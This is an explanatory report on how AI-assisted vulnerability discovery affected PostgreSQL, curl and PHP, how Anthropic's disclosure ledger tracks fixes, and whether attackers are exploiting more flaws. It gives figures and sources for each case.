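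Some users thought the project was being too strict. An anonymous commenter on Haas's post asked how much extra reliability could justify removing three large features so late, given that earlier versions had been reliable enough. Another replied that attackers have language models too, so the database needs to be more secure than before. That is a good reason to fix security flaws quickly, but a weaker one to withdraw a feature whose remaining bugs are mostly harmless. However, a harmless-looking bug can turn out to be a security flaw.

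### Explanations other than AI

Eisentraut blamed AI only in part. He first suggested that the code may just not have been good enough, then that the developers might by coincidence have attempted several features in the same year that were too hard to finish. Some of the withdrawn features were his own, so he was also criticising himself.

He also thought the project suffered because it had no way to release a feature as experimental and improve it later. Misunderstandings about whether this was possible had affected some of the work.

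He largely rejected "vibe coding", in which a programmer lets an AI model write the code and barely checks it, as an explanation. As far as he could tell, the developers had written most or all of the withdrawn features well before this was possible, and before AI-assisted review was as good as it is now. The reviewers of 2026 were therefore judging the code by a stricter standard than its developers had worked to.

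AI-assisted discovery, which Haas and Eisentraut both describe from experience, explains much better than weak code or coincidence why changes to the previous release rose by 75% and why security fixes went from 11 in May to 52 in November. It also explains why the problems came to light in a few months rather than over several years. Weak code and coincidence are plausible reasons why particular features failed, and the commit message about design issues is evidence of weak code, but neither explains the increases.

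### The release in November

In late September the PostgreSQL project still hoped to release version 19 in October, but on 15 October it set a new date of 19 November. The PostgreSQL Global Development Group's *PostgreSQL 19 RC 1 Released!* (2026) explained that the update due on 12 November would contain many fixes, and that the release team wanted them in version 19 before it came out. Otherwise, anyone who installed the new version in October would have had to update it within weeks. The developers had already withdrawn the troubled features by 15 October, so the official reason for the last part of the delay was the number of fixes.

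Version 19 came out on the new date, about five weeks after the usual release period ended. The delay itself did not worry Haas much, but he was less sure the project could ever catch up with its old bugs.

The finished version has about half as many major features as the developers had expected, by Eisentraut's rough estimate. It includes REPACK, which can now reorganise a table while people keep using it, according to the PostgreSQL Global Development Group's *PostgreSQL 19 Released!* (2026). Administrators can also stop the database from switching to a slower way of running a query. Another new command lets an application wait until a standby server has caught up, so that it can read the data it has just written. The other two features kept from Haas's list are the import of statistics and faster checks on the links between tables, according to the release notes (PostgreSQL Global Development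 Group, 2026).

The new version can also copy sequences, the counters that generate identification numbers, from one server to another. Developers had withdrawn that feature from an earlier version, and Eisentraut expects many of the features they withdrew in 2026 to return as well.

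## How many of the flaws AI reports to open-source projects have been fixed?

By 2 November 2026, open-source maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 12%. Anthropic (2026) publishes these figures on a dashboard that tracks what its Claude models find in open-source code, including through Project Glasswing. Other companies run similar searches, but in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity called Anthropic the first to do so publicly enough for outsiders to examine the work.

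The 12% figure is only a rough guide to how well maintainers are coping. Many of the reports were recent, some were wrong, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of what its models had found.

### How the ledger works

Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a hash of each finding instead of a plain list of unfixed flaws, which attackers could use. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, but nobody has a practical way to work out the document from its hash or to write a different document with the same hash.

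Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the procedure. The document behind each hash names the project and explains what the flaw is, where it is in the code and how to reproduce it. At first the ledger contains only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has told the maintainers about the flaw, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project and the type of flaw, and normally releases the document too. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

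A match shows that Anthropic has not changed its description of the flaw since it published the hash. It is not evidence that the flaw is real or has been fixed. It also doesn't confirm the ledger's dates, which come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. Outsiders need their own saved copies of the ledger to check those dates.

### The figures from May

Anthropic opened the dashboard on 22 May. The next day, an Oracle engineer copied its main figures into an email to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings in total. Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. Of those 97, 88 had a public identifier, either a CVE record or a GitHub Security Advisory.

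Two ratios from these figures circulated widely:

- 97 ÷ 1,596 = 6.1% of the reported flaws
- 97 ÷ 23,019 = 0.4% of all findings

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), for example, gave them as roughly 6% and less than 1%. It also wrongly described the 1,596 as part of the 10,000 serious flaws that Project Glasswing found in its first month. Anthropic's partners found those 10,000 in their own software, while the 1,596 came from Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects and included minor flaws.

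The 0.4% is almost useless for judging how fast maintainers work, because Anthropic had not yet sent them 21,423 of the findings, or 93%. Nobody had checked most of those findings either. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability as a finding before any person has looked at it.

The 6% is closer to a fix rate, but most of the reports were only weeks old. If maintainers fixed every flaw exactly 60 days after hearing of it, a count on day 59 would give a fix rate of zero. Anthropic noted in May that the 90-day window had barely begun, and that it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released without an advisory. It also accepted that its reports were adding to the load on people who already had too much to do.

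The patch rate was 6% overall, but it was much higher for serious flaws than for minor ones. Anthropic estimated that 530 of the reported flaws were high or critical in severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of those, or 14%. They had patched 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. Maintainers were apparently fixing the worst flaws first.

Anthropic's two-week average for fixing a serious flaw includes only flaws that have been fixed, and 455 of the 530 were still open. The true average will be longer, possibly much longer.

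### Doubts about the data

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches. "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," he wrote on 8 June, objecting that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The age of the reports explains much of the low number, and withholding the details of unfixed flaws is normal practice. But Schneier was right that outsiders could check very little. A ledger of hashes is useful to them only once its owner starts to reveal the details behind the hashes.

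A day later, Garrity found that the ledger had not changed in almost three weeks. It listed only 27 findings as fixed, although Anthropic had announced 88 with public identifiers. It also lacked CVE-2026-4747, the only Mythos Preview discovery listed with a CVE number in the original Project Glasswing announcement. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic disclosing them, and another 168 would pass it within a month.

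Garrity also thought Anthropic's disclosure policy contradicted itself. In one passage, Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner. In another, it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two are consistent if Anthropic meant to release a little information at first and the rest later. The policy also allowed a 14-day extension for maintainers who were making progress, so ten late findings did not necessarily breach it.

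By late July, that excuse was less convincing. The ledger still had its original 1,611 entries, and more than 150 findings were past the deadline, The Next Web reported, citing VulnCheck's half-year study. VulnCheck had found published CVE records for 126 of the entries.

Anthropic updated the ledger around the end of August. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 entries, of which:

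- 2,096 had gone to maintainers and had no confirmed fix
- 202 were fixed
- 191 had apparently not gone to maintainers yet
- 245 were withdrawn
- 2 were duplicates

Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 patched findings, more than twice as many as the ledger. Garrity suspected that AI had helped to compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough. Anthropic also withholds details for some time after a patch, so part of the gap may be fixes that it knew about but was not ready to show in the ledger. That delay would not explain why Garrity found 82 CVE records in the main ledger and only 70 in the separate list of CVEs.

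He also noticed that the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings it had checked were real. This objection is weaker because Anthropic withdraws an entry not only when the finding was mistaken, but also when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the description produced a new hash, in which case the same flaw gets another entry. The 91.4% also applies only to findings that outside security firms had reviewed, and it counts known flaws as real.

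Garrity's argument about the risk of waiting was stronger. Maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed findings before Anthropic reported them, and attackers could likewise discover flaws that are still waiting to be reported.

Anthropic came closest to a reply on 8 October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It said it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". That explains why it had not reported some findings, but not why the ledger went months without updates. Anthropic has since explained some corrections in its notes on the dashboard. For instance, the total number of reports fell between October and November because many turned out to duplicate its other findings. CVE-2026-4747 is now on the public list.

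### The figures from November

The table combines the May figures with those Garrity recorded after the first update and those on Anthropic's dashboard on 2 November.

| | 22 May | Around end of August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6.1% | – | 12.4% |
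| Patches as a share of findings | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Both ratios rose, and so did the number of flaws waiting for a fix. Reports without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. In those five months or so, Anthropic sent maintainers a net 3,491 reports, and maintainers patched 532 flaws.

The 12% is still partly based on reports that maintainers had only just received. The 1,596 reports made by 22 May are a better test, because all of them were more than five months old by November. Anthropic doesn't publish a separate fix rate for them, but the totals set an upper limit. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those reports. By the same reasoning, no more than 26% had a known patch around the end of August, when all of them had passed the 90-day mark.

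Some of the reports from May were false or duplicates, and maintainers may have fixed others without Anthropic noticing, so the true share could be somewhat above these limits. But many of the 629 patches must have been for later reports, which would put the share well below the limits. It seems safe to conclude that maintainers do not fix most of these flaws within the customary 90 days.

Much of the delay happens before maintainers are told about a flaw. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were already known or did not need reporting, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has lacked the capacity to report many confirmed flaws. It had sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without outside review. The remaining findings, about 28,000, had been neither reviewed nor reported.

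In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to report everything its models had found at its pace so far. The same calculation in November gives more than four years, even if the models found nothing new. That estimate is too pessimistic if many candidates are duplicates or false. But Anthropic's count of candidates rose by almost 9,000 in the month or so after its October post, while the number reviewed rose by only a few hundred.

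The 733 public identifiers on the November dashboard are not a count of fixes, because one flaw can have both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory, and either can be published before the flaw is patched.

### curl's month without reports

Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads curl, has described how these reports burden the people who receive them. Companies build curl into phones, cars, televisions and many other products, and he estimates that it has thirty billion installations. On 26 May, in *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) reported that the project was getting more than one security report a day on average, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024.

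The reports were also much better than before. Besides checking and patching each real flaw, the maintainers have to work out when it entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work. For the first time, his wife told him she was concerned about his working hours, and he was worried about his teammates.

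Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (15 June 2026) that curl would not accept vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. The maintainers had been under huge pressure for about four months, did not expect the flood of reports to end and needed a rest. They would also ignore reports sent by email. The public tracker for ordinary bugs stayed open, and customers with paid support contracts kept their full service. Anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August.

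No emergency came up during the pause. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) recalled that one report was sent to his private address and that he ignored it. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing other people's changes and improving neglected parts of the program. Several other open-source projects also took time off. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

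He also noted that no company had bought a support contract out of worry, and concluded that commercial users were not concerned. He may be right, but companies that did not know they used curl, or had not heard of the pause, would not have bought one either.

The pause delayed the next release, version 8.22.0, by two weeks, to 2 September. The maintainers wanted the extra time to deal with whatever had piled up. That version fixed nine security flaws in curl after a 70-day cycle. The June release before it had fixed 18, a record at the time, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). The release after it fixed 22 in six weeks, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). This pattern suggests that the pause postponed some of the work to the autumn, though a continuing rise in reports could also explain it.

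One of those 22 flaws allowed a malicious server to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, though only under conditions that Stenberg considered extremely hard to meet. Luna Tong at Anthropic reported the flaw on 15 September, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours. They brought the next release forward by two weeks and released a fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. If the report had come on 1 July, nobody would have read it for a month because of the pause.

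The pressure returned, and on 26 October curl stopped using coordinated disclosure for flaws of low or medium severity. It now asks people to report these in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them, while reports of serious flaws stay private. Stenberg conceded that the change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix, but he saw no way to avoid this. He wrote that by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

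### False reports and true ones that still take time

In a collection of autumn posts headed by *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg wrote that "slop", the poor AI reports that maintainers had complained of in earlier years, had practically gone from curl since the spring. Every one of the hundreds of reports in recent months had involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate, although far too long. He found this "high volume, high quality" reporting a much harder problem than slop.

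Survey evidence is less encouraging about quality. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, found that 69% of maintainers of large projects were seeing more contributions because of AI. According to 李, a quarter of those contributions were slop submitted unchecked. The survey covers all contributions, not just vulnerability reports, so it does not contradict Stenberg. His project may also attract more skilled researchers than most.

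A valid vulnerability report can take more of a maintainer's time than a false one, because the flaw has to be fixed after the report has been read and tested. On 5 November, for example, the curl project received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a free service it had joined, in which Anthropic's models scan a project's code and send the results without human review. The maintainers worked through all 45 claims.

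| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | Assessment, fix, CVE record and advisory |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | Assessment and fix |
| Not a bug | 3 | Assessment only |
| Completely wrong | 1 | Assessment only |

The last report described the problem backwards. Its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The model identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Part of that increase came from curl recently raising its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but too often classified bugs as vulnerabilities.

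Anthropic's model had rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity, and Stenberg considered the problems more theoretical than those that users run into and report. The reports still took days of work. Some came with patches that were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the long report and write the fix. When Stenberg wrote his post, the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. That is a far higher rate than the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard, but curl had asked for these reports and has people who work on it full time.

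The same difference in standards affects Anthropic's figures. By November, outside firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. They counted flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers were unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code normally never runs. If a maintainer declines to fix such a flaw, it stays on the dashboard as unpatched, even though it may put nobody at risk. So the 4,458 unpatched reports are not all dangerous flaws that still need a fix.

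Maintainers also tend to consider the flaws less serious than Claude does. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger at the end of August, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way, by Garrity's count. The outside firms agree with Claude much more often, giving the same rating to 88% of the 1,868 findings in Anthropic's November comparison. The two samples differ, and maintainers have rated only some of the flaws. But maintainers know best how people use their software, and if they are right, around half of the flaws that Claude considers serious can wait.

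Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the tool as designed for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many cannot. Anthropic has offered money and computing for others. In August it set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their projects, SecurityWeek reported. Stenberg was glad to have the bugs in curl fixed, but said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

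## Why did flaws in PHP stay unfixed until October 2026?

In 2024 the developers of PHP, which about 70% of websites run on, noticed a flaw that could in theory let an attacker take over a web server. Nobody had found a way to carry out the attack, and the developers couldn't agree on a repair that was safe to release, so the flaw stayed unfixed. In August 2026 researchers used AI tools to build a working exploit. The developers then finished a fix in ten weeks and released it as an emergency patch on 21 October.

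The flaw is one of a pair known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, either one lets someone without an account run code on a web server. The fullest account of the delay is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), which the PHP Foundation published on the same day as the patches. The Foundation is a non-profit that pays for some of the work on PHP.

### A repair nobody could agree on

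In 2024, PHP had its first external security audit in years. A developer under contract to the PHP Foundation was fixing one of the audit's findings when signs appeared of a separate problem with PHP's memory management. Someone suggested how an attacker might exploit it, but nobody found a practical way to do so. The security team also had to deal with other flaws whose effects were clear.

By the Foundation's account, only one of the two PHP2Shell flaws dates back to 2024, and the team worked on several repairs for it. Each risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to knock sites offline, or requiring code changes in many add-ons. News reports have simplified this history. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, wrote that officials "took no action". Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote that several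 bugs researchers had found remained because nobody could exploit them.

The security team made decisions by consensus, and its members feared the consequences of a wrong choice. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making process and lack of resources.

Both explanations serve the Foundation's interests, since the security team operates separately from it and the post asks for money from companies that depend on PHP. But the details about the competing fixes are specific and embarrassing, and nobody involved seems to have disputed them.

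The team also had good reason to be careful. Almost every request to a PHP website passes through the code in question, so a bad repair would have broken sites immediately, while an attack was only a possibility. Suppose a fix would certainly break 1% of websites, an exploit would let attackers into 50%, and a break-in does ten times as much harm as a breakage. Releasing the fix is then worthwhile if the chance of an exploit is above 1 in 500. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a remote danger can justify a disruptive repair in software this common. The best argument for waiting is that the team could still release a fix if someone found a way to attack, but this works only if the person who finds it tells the team first.

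### Who was paid to work on it

The PHP Foundation's director told Reuters in October that the Foundation was under-funded and had one full-time staff member, according to a report that Whittaker cites. That count evidently leaves out some of the people the Foundation pays. In May, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team funded by Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that finances open-source security. The grant paid for one engineer, Volker Dusch, to work full-time for six months, according to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*. Alexandre Daubois joined in July to help with security reports, and Daniel Scherzer joined in September to make the code more resistant to attack.

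By autumn, at least three people had paid security roles, though some may have been part-time. None of those roles existed when work on the fix first stalled. The security team that receives the reports also includes volunteers.

A week before the emergency patches, Daubois (2026) reported in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team had published 15 CVE records since 1 July and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not describe a vulnerability or could not be reproduced. A person had to look at each closed report, and Daubois acknowledged that there was still a backlog. The team used a restricted OpenAI model to check claims and group reports with the same cause, but people decided every case and wrote or reviewed every patch.

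From August, fixing the memory flaw was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. Several people worked on it full-time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. The Foundation says this would have been impossible without its funding, which is probably true. This work also presumably left less time for the other reports in the queue.

### How AI changed the decision

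On 30 July the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP through Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects. The programme gives projects access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack with the same cause as the 2024 problem, and OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. The cloud security company Wiz reported another way to attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more in September.

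Wiz described the attack as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and said that AI models had greatly lowered the barrier, in an analysis quoted in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026). Wiz sells security products and helped with the discovery, so it has reasons to stress how remarkable the work was. Still, three groups found ways to exploit the flaw within two weeks of each other, after the developers had failed to find any in 2024.

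AI was only one difference between 2024 and 2026. In 2026 specialists set out to break PHP, whereas in 2024 a small team with plenty of other work had briefly considered one odd bug. An earlier scan with Claude Mythos doesn't seem to have been enough to make the danger clear, as the Foundation credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with doing that.

AI Weekly's headline fits this case only loosely, because a person noticed the flaw long before AI tools could have overwhelmed anyone with reports. The flaw stayed in the backlog because the developers decided to leave it there, or repeatedly failed to decide. They had treated it as less urgent because they knew of no way to exploit it, and AI tools helped to find one.

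Other projects' backlogs depend on similar judgements, most of which may be right. But a judgement that a flaw is too hard to exploit can go out of date when a better model appears, even if the code hasn't changed. Maintainers would have to review such flaws again from time to time, adding work for teams that are already behind. The risk also affects curl's new policy of taking reports of less serious flaws in public, which is safe only as long as attackers can't do more with those flaws than the maintainers expect.

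### The leak

The patches came 71 days after Calif's report, within the customary 90. The Foundation and its partners used part of that time to give the fix privately to distributors, which package software for users, so that most users could update as soon as the flaws became public. They planned to release the patches on 22 October.

On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the two CVE numbers began to circulate on forums and social media. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the posts gave the wrong release time and a severity score of 10 instead of 9.2, but no technical details. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reported that the source was a forum user who did not know the information was under embargo. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day. It decided against releasing the patches immediately because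 distributors were still packaging them, and many users would have had no easy way to update.

About five hours later, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes they helped others develop attacks faster. Early on 21 October, before the official release, Chainguard, one of the companies with advance access, published software that contained the fix. Attackers could then study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond when Greig asked for comment.

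The leak doesn't explain the earliest attack. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers began to circulate. Whittaker thinks some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws on their own. If they found the flaws on their own, even 71 days was too long.

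### Buying time

After the maintainers released the patches, operators still had to install them. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent 21 October working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked. The security practitioner Sanabria pointed out that PHP also runs on old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, though he considered these low-risk unless outsiders could reach them.

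Some operators had no official patch to install. The flaws affect versions of PHP going back to 5.4, but the project supports only 8.2 and later. According to Greig, VirusTotal, a Google service that analyses suspicious files, counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them used versions that no longer receive updates. Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

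Many operators therefore looked for other ways to protect themselves. Dutch, French and Finnish authorities took websites offline. According to Greig, hundreds of sites went offline in total, including company sites. Reuters, cited by Krebs, reported that an EU agency had warned that shutdowns might be necessary while the PHP project prepared its patches.

Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, offered a less drastic form of protection by blocking requests that looked like attempts to use the flaws, starting at 03:02 UTC on 21 October. This kind of filter can protect sites that haven't installed the patch, including those that can't. But it covers only sites that use Cloudflare, and attackers may find a variant of the attack that it doesn't recognise.

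### Were the shutdowns excessive?

People in the security industry were still arguing about the response in December, when Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether PHP2Shell had been a "real emergency or mass hysteria". The main evidence for an overreaction is that the feared wave of break-ins had not arrived by the end of October, and that Sanabria found none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work.

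Operators could not know this on 21 October, but they did know that the flaws were critical, someone had already tried to use them, and anyone could now compare the old code with the new. Taking a public information site down for a day does little harm compared with a break-in. The harm is much greater for an online shop or a benefits office, where filtering may be the better choice. Sanabria hoped the alarm had helped security staff get the support they needed for urgent patching.

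The difficulty of the attack probably protected the web more than the shutdowns did. Huge numbers of unpatched servers stayed online and attackers did not take them over on a large scale, so the lack of break-ins does not show that the shutdowns worked. With hindsight, many of the sites that closed could have stayed open, but closing for a few hours was reasonable given what their operators knew.

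### What attackers achieved

By 26 October researchers had confirmed successful attacks only on decoy servers, which they leave exposed on purpose to record what attackers do. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on unpatched decoys. He had set up the decoys to make the attack easier, so his results don't show how often it would work on ordinary servers.

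The Delft Threat Intelligence Lab's decoys and monitoring equipment had recorded more than 50,000 attack attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. The busiest hour so far was on the morning of 26 October. Most of the addresses had only sent probes, but 171 had gone on to send code.

Evidence of real victims was much weaker. On 23 October, the security company Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but it withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr said there had been no reliable, indiscriminate exploitation so far. Whittaker, who had expected mass hacks, wrote on 30 October that the embargo had largely held and the world had been lucky.

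A Tom's Hardware headline on 4 November, above Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, went further and described an exploit that "ravages servers". That description is hard to reconcile with the reports from the week before. Irei's question a month later would also have been strange if attackers had broken into many sites by then. Unreported break-ins are still possible, however, and the security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished exploit that works against standard server set-ups. If criminals build a similar one, unpatched servers will be in much greater danger.

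### Further repairs in November

On 23 October the PHP project disclosed another flaw that might let an attacker run code on a server. It affected only unusual set-ups, and the developers thought an attack unlikely, so they left the fix for the next routine release, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026). This resembles the judgement of 2024, but this time the developers published the flaw, told users which feature to turn off in the meantime, and scheduled the fix for a specific release. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, expected the fix on 19 November, less than four weeks later.

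Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the patches released that day covered seven critical flaws, and that one of them corrected an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Four days later, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) reported that another flaw, phpAfterShell, reopened the same line of attack. The security team had feared in 2024 that this part of PHP would be hard to repair properly, and evidently it was right. The Foundation says that the team has begun to change its rules so that a majority can decide, and that a serious flaw with a stalled fix would now reach the Foundation's leadership much sooner.

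## Are attackers using the flaws before they are fixed?

Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but still only a tiny share of those that people and AI tools found. The flaws they exploited were usually public already. Of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026, about 23% showed signs of attack on or before the day their CVE record came out. The first known attacks on the rest came later, when a patch normally existed.

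By Talos's count, which Hinton reports, Microsoft's September update covered 975 flaws, and attackers had already used three of them. The October update covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had already used one. The October figure is from the day of the release, so it leaves out any later attacks on computers without the update.

### Four counts of exploited flaws

Four security organisations published figures on exploitation between July and October. VulnCheck's were the most reassuring. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) reported that the firm added 495 flaws to its KEV catalog in six months, 10% more than in the previous six months, while new CVE records grew by 45%. The ratio of exploited flaws to new records fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

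Talos also found that exploitation had grown more slowly than discovery. Google's figures are more worrying. Its Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 new flaws under attack in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig. In *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that the security company Rapid7 counted 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter.

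| Organisation | What it counted | Period in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Additions to its own KEV catalog | January to June | 495, up 10% on the previous six months |
| Talos | Additions to CISA's KEV catalog | Probably January to September | Up 37% on a year earlier |
| Google | Flaws disclosed and exploited in the period | January to August | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |
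| Rapid7 | Newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity | July to September | 43 |

Part of the disagreement is about whether to look at the share of flaws that attackers exploit or at the number. Suppose makers publish 10,000 flaws in one year and attackers exploit 100 of them. If those figures grow at the rates Talos found, 105% and 37%, there will be 20,500 flaws the next year and attackers will exploit 137 of them. The share falls from 1% to 0.67%, but defenders have 37 more exploited flaws to deal with. The lower share helps them only in that most of the new flaws can wait.

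Google's count of exploited flaws suggests that the share of published flaws that attackers exploit has fallen only slightly. Google counted an average of 17.6 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up 67% from 10.6 a month in 2025. The number of CVE records published per month rose by about 77% between the same periods, based on Epoch AI's totals for 2026 and CVE.ICU's for 2025. This comparison is rough because the exploited flaws and the totals come from different organisations.

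The lists also differ greatly in scope. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its catalog in 2025, about seven times Google's count for the year. A third of the 495 flaws it added in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the programs people use to run websites, and many of those were in add-ons for WordPress. CISA's catalog is narrower. In those six months, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy servers, and only 12 of the 61 were in CISA's catalog.

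A catalog of exploited flaws, like the CVE total, can grow because record-keeping improves. Garrity links a jump in exploited flaws since 2024 to three WordPress security companies that began issuing many more CVE numbers. Attackers may have been using similar flaws for years before anyone assigned them numbers.

The figures also cover different periods. VulnCheck's end in June, when the surge in discovery had barely begun, and compare consecutive half-years, whereas Talos compares with a year earlier. VulnCheck's totals imply that it added about 434 flaws in the first half of 2025, so its increase over a year was about 14%, still well below Talos's 37%. The published totals don't show whether exploitation sped up over the summer or CISA's list simply grew faster than VulnCheck's.

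All four counts will probably rise as more evidence comes in. In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that its numbers may change as researchers discover past incidents. For VulnCheck's exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days. If this holds for the flaws published in October, the first evidence for about half of the exploited ones won't appear until January 2027 or later. So it is too early to say that attackers have ignored the autumn's record numbers of flaws.

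### Flaws and break-ins

These lists count each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand, so none of them measures how much damage attackers do. Talos points out that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets and can use the same ones repeatedly. More than a third of the flaws under active attack date from 2025 or earlier.

Verizon's annual data breach report counts break-ins instead. This year's edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. Attackers most often got in by exploiting a known vulnerability, which they did in 31% of the breaches. That share is up 55% from the previous year, when it must have been about 20%. But most of these breaches probably happened before the large AI search programmes began in spring 2026. If so, exploitation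 was already growing for other reasons, and some of the growth in this year's counts might have happened without AI.

Attackers also don't always favor the software where AI is finding the most flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck's largest category of exploited flaws was content management systems, with 163, followed by network edge devices, with 68. Edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, connect a company's network to the internet, so attackers can reach them from anywhere. Much of the growth in CVE records, by contrast, comes from large companies searching their own products.

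The Next Web's argument that attackers never reach a flaw that the software's maker finds and patches is true only for users who install the patch before attackers have studied it.

### Are AI-found flaws more dangerous?

VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. This was close to its rate of 1.4% for all flaws, so VulnCheck concluded that finding a flaw with AI did not make attackers more likely to exploit it.

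Fourteen is a small number, and chance could easily have made it larger or smaller. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, runs from 0.8% to 2.2%, or about 8 to 23 of the 1,061 flaws. So the true rate for AI-found flaws could be as low as just over half of 1.4%, or as high as just over one and a half times 1.4%.

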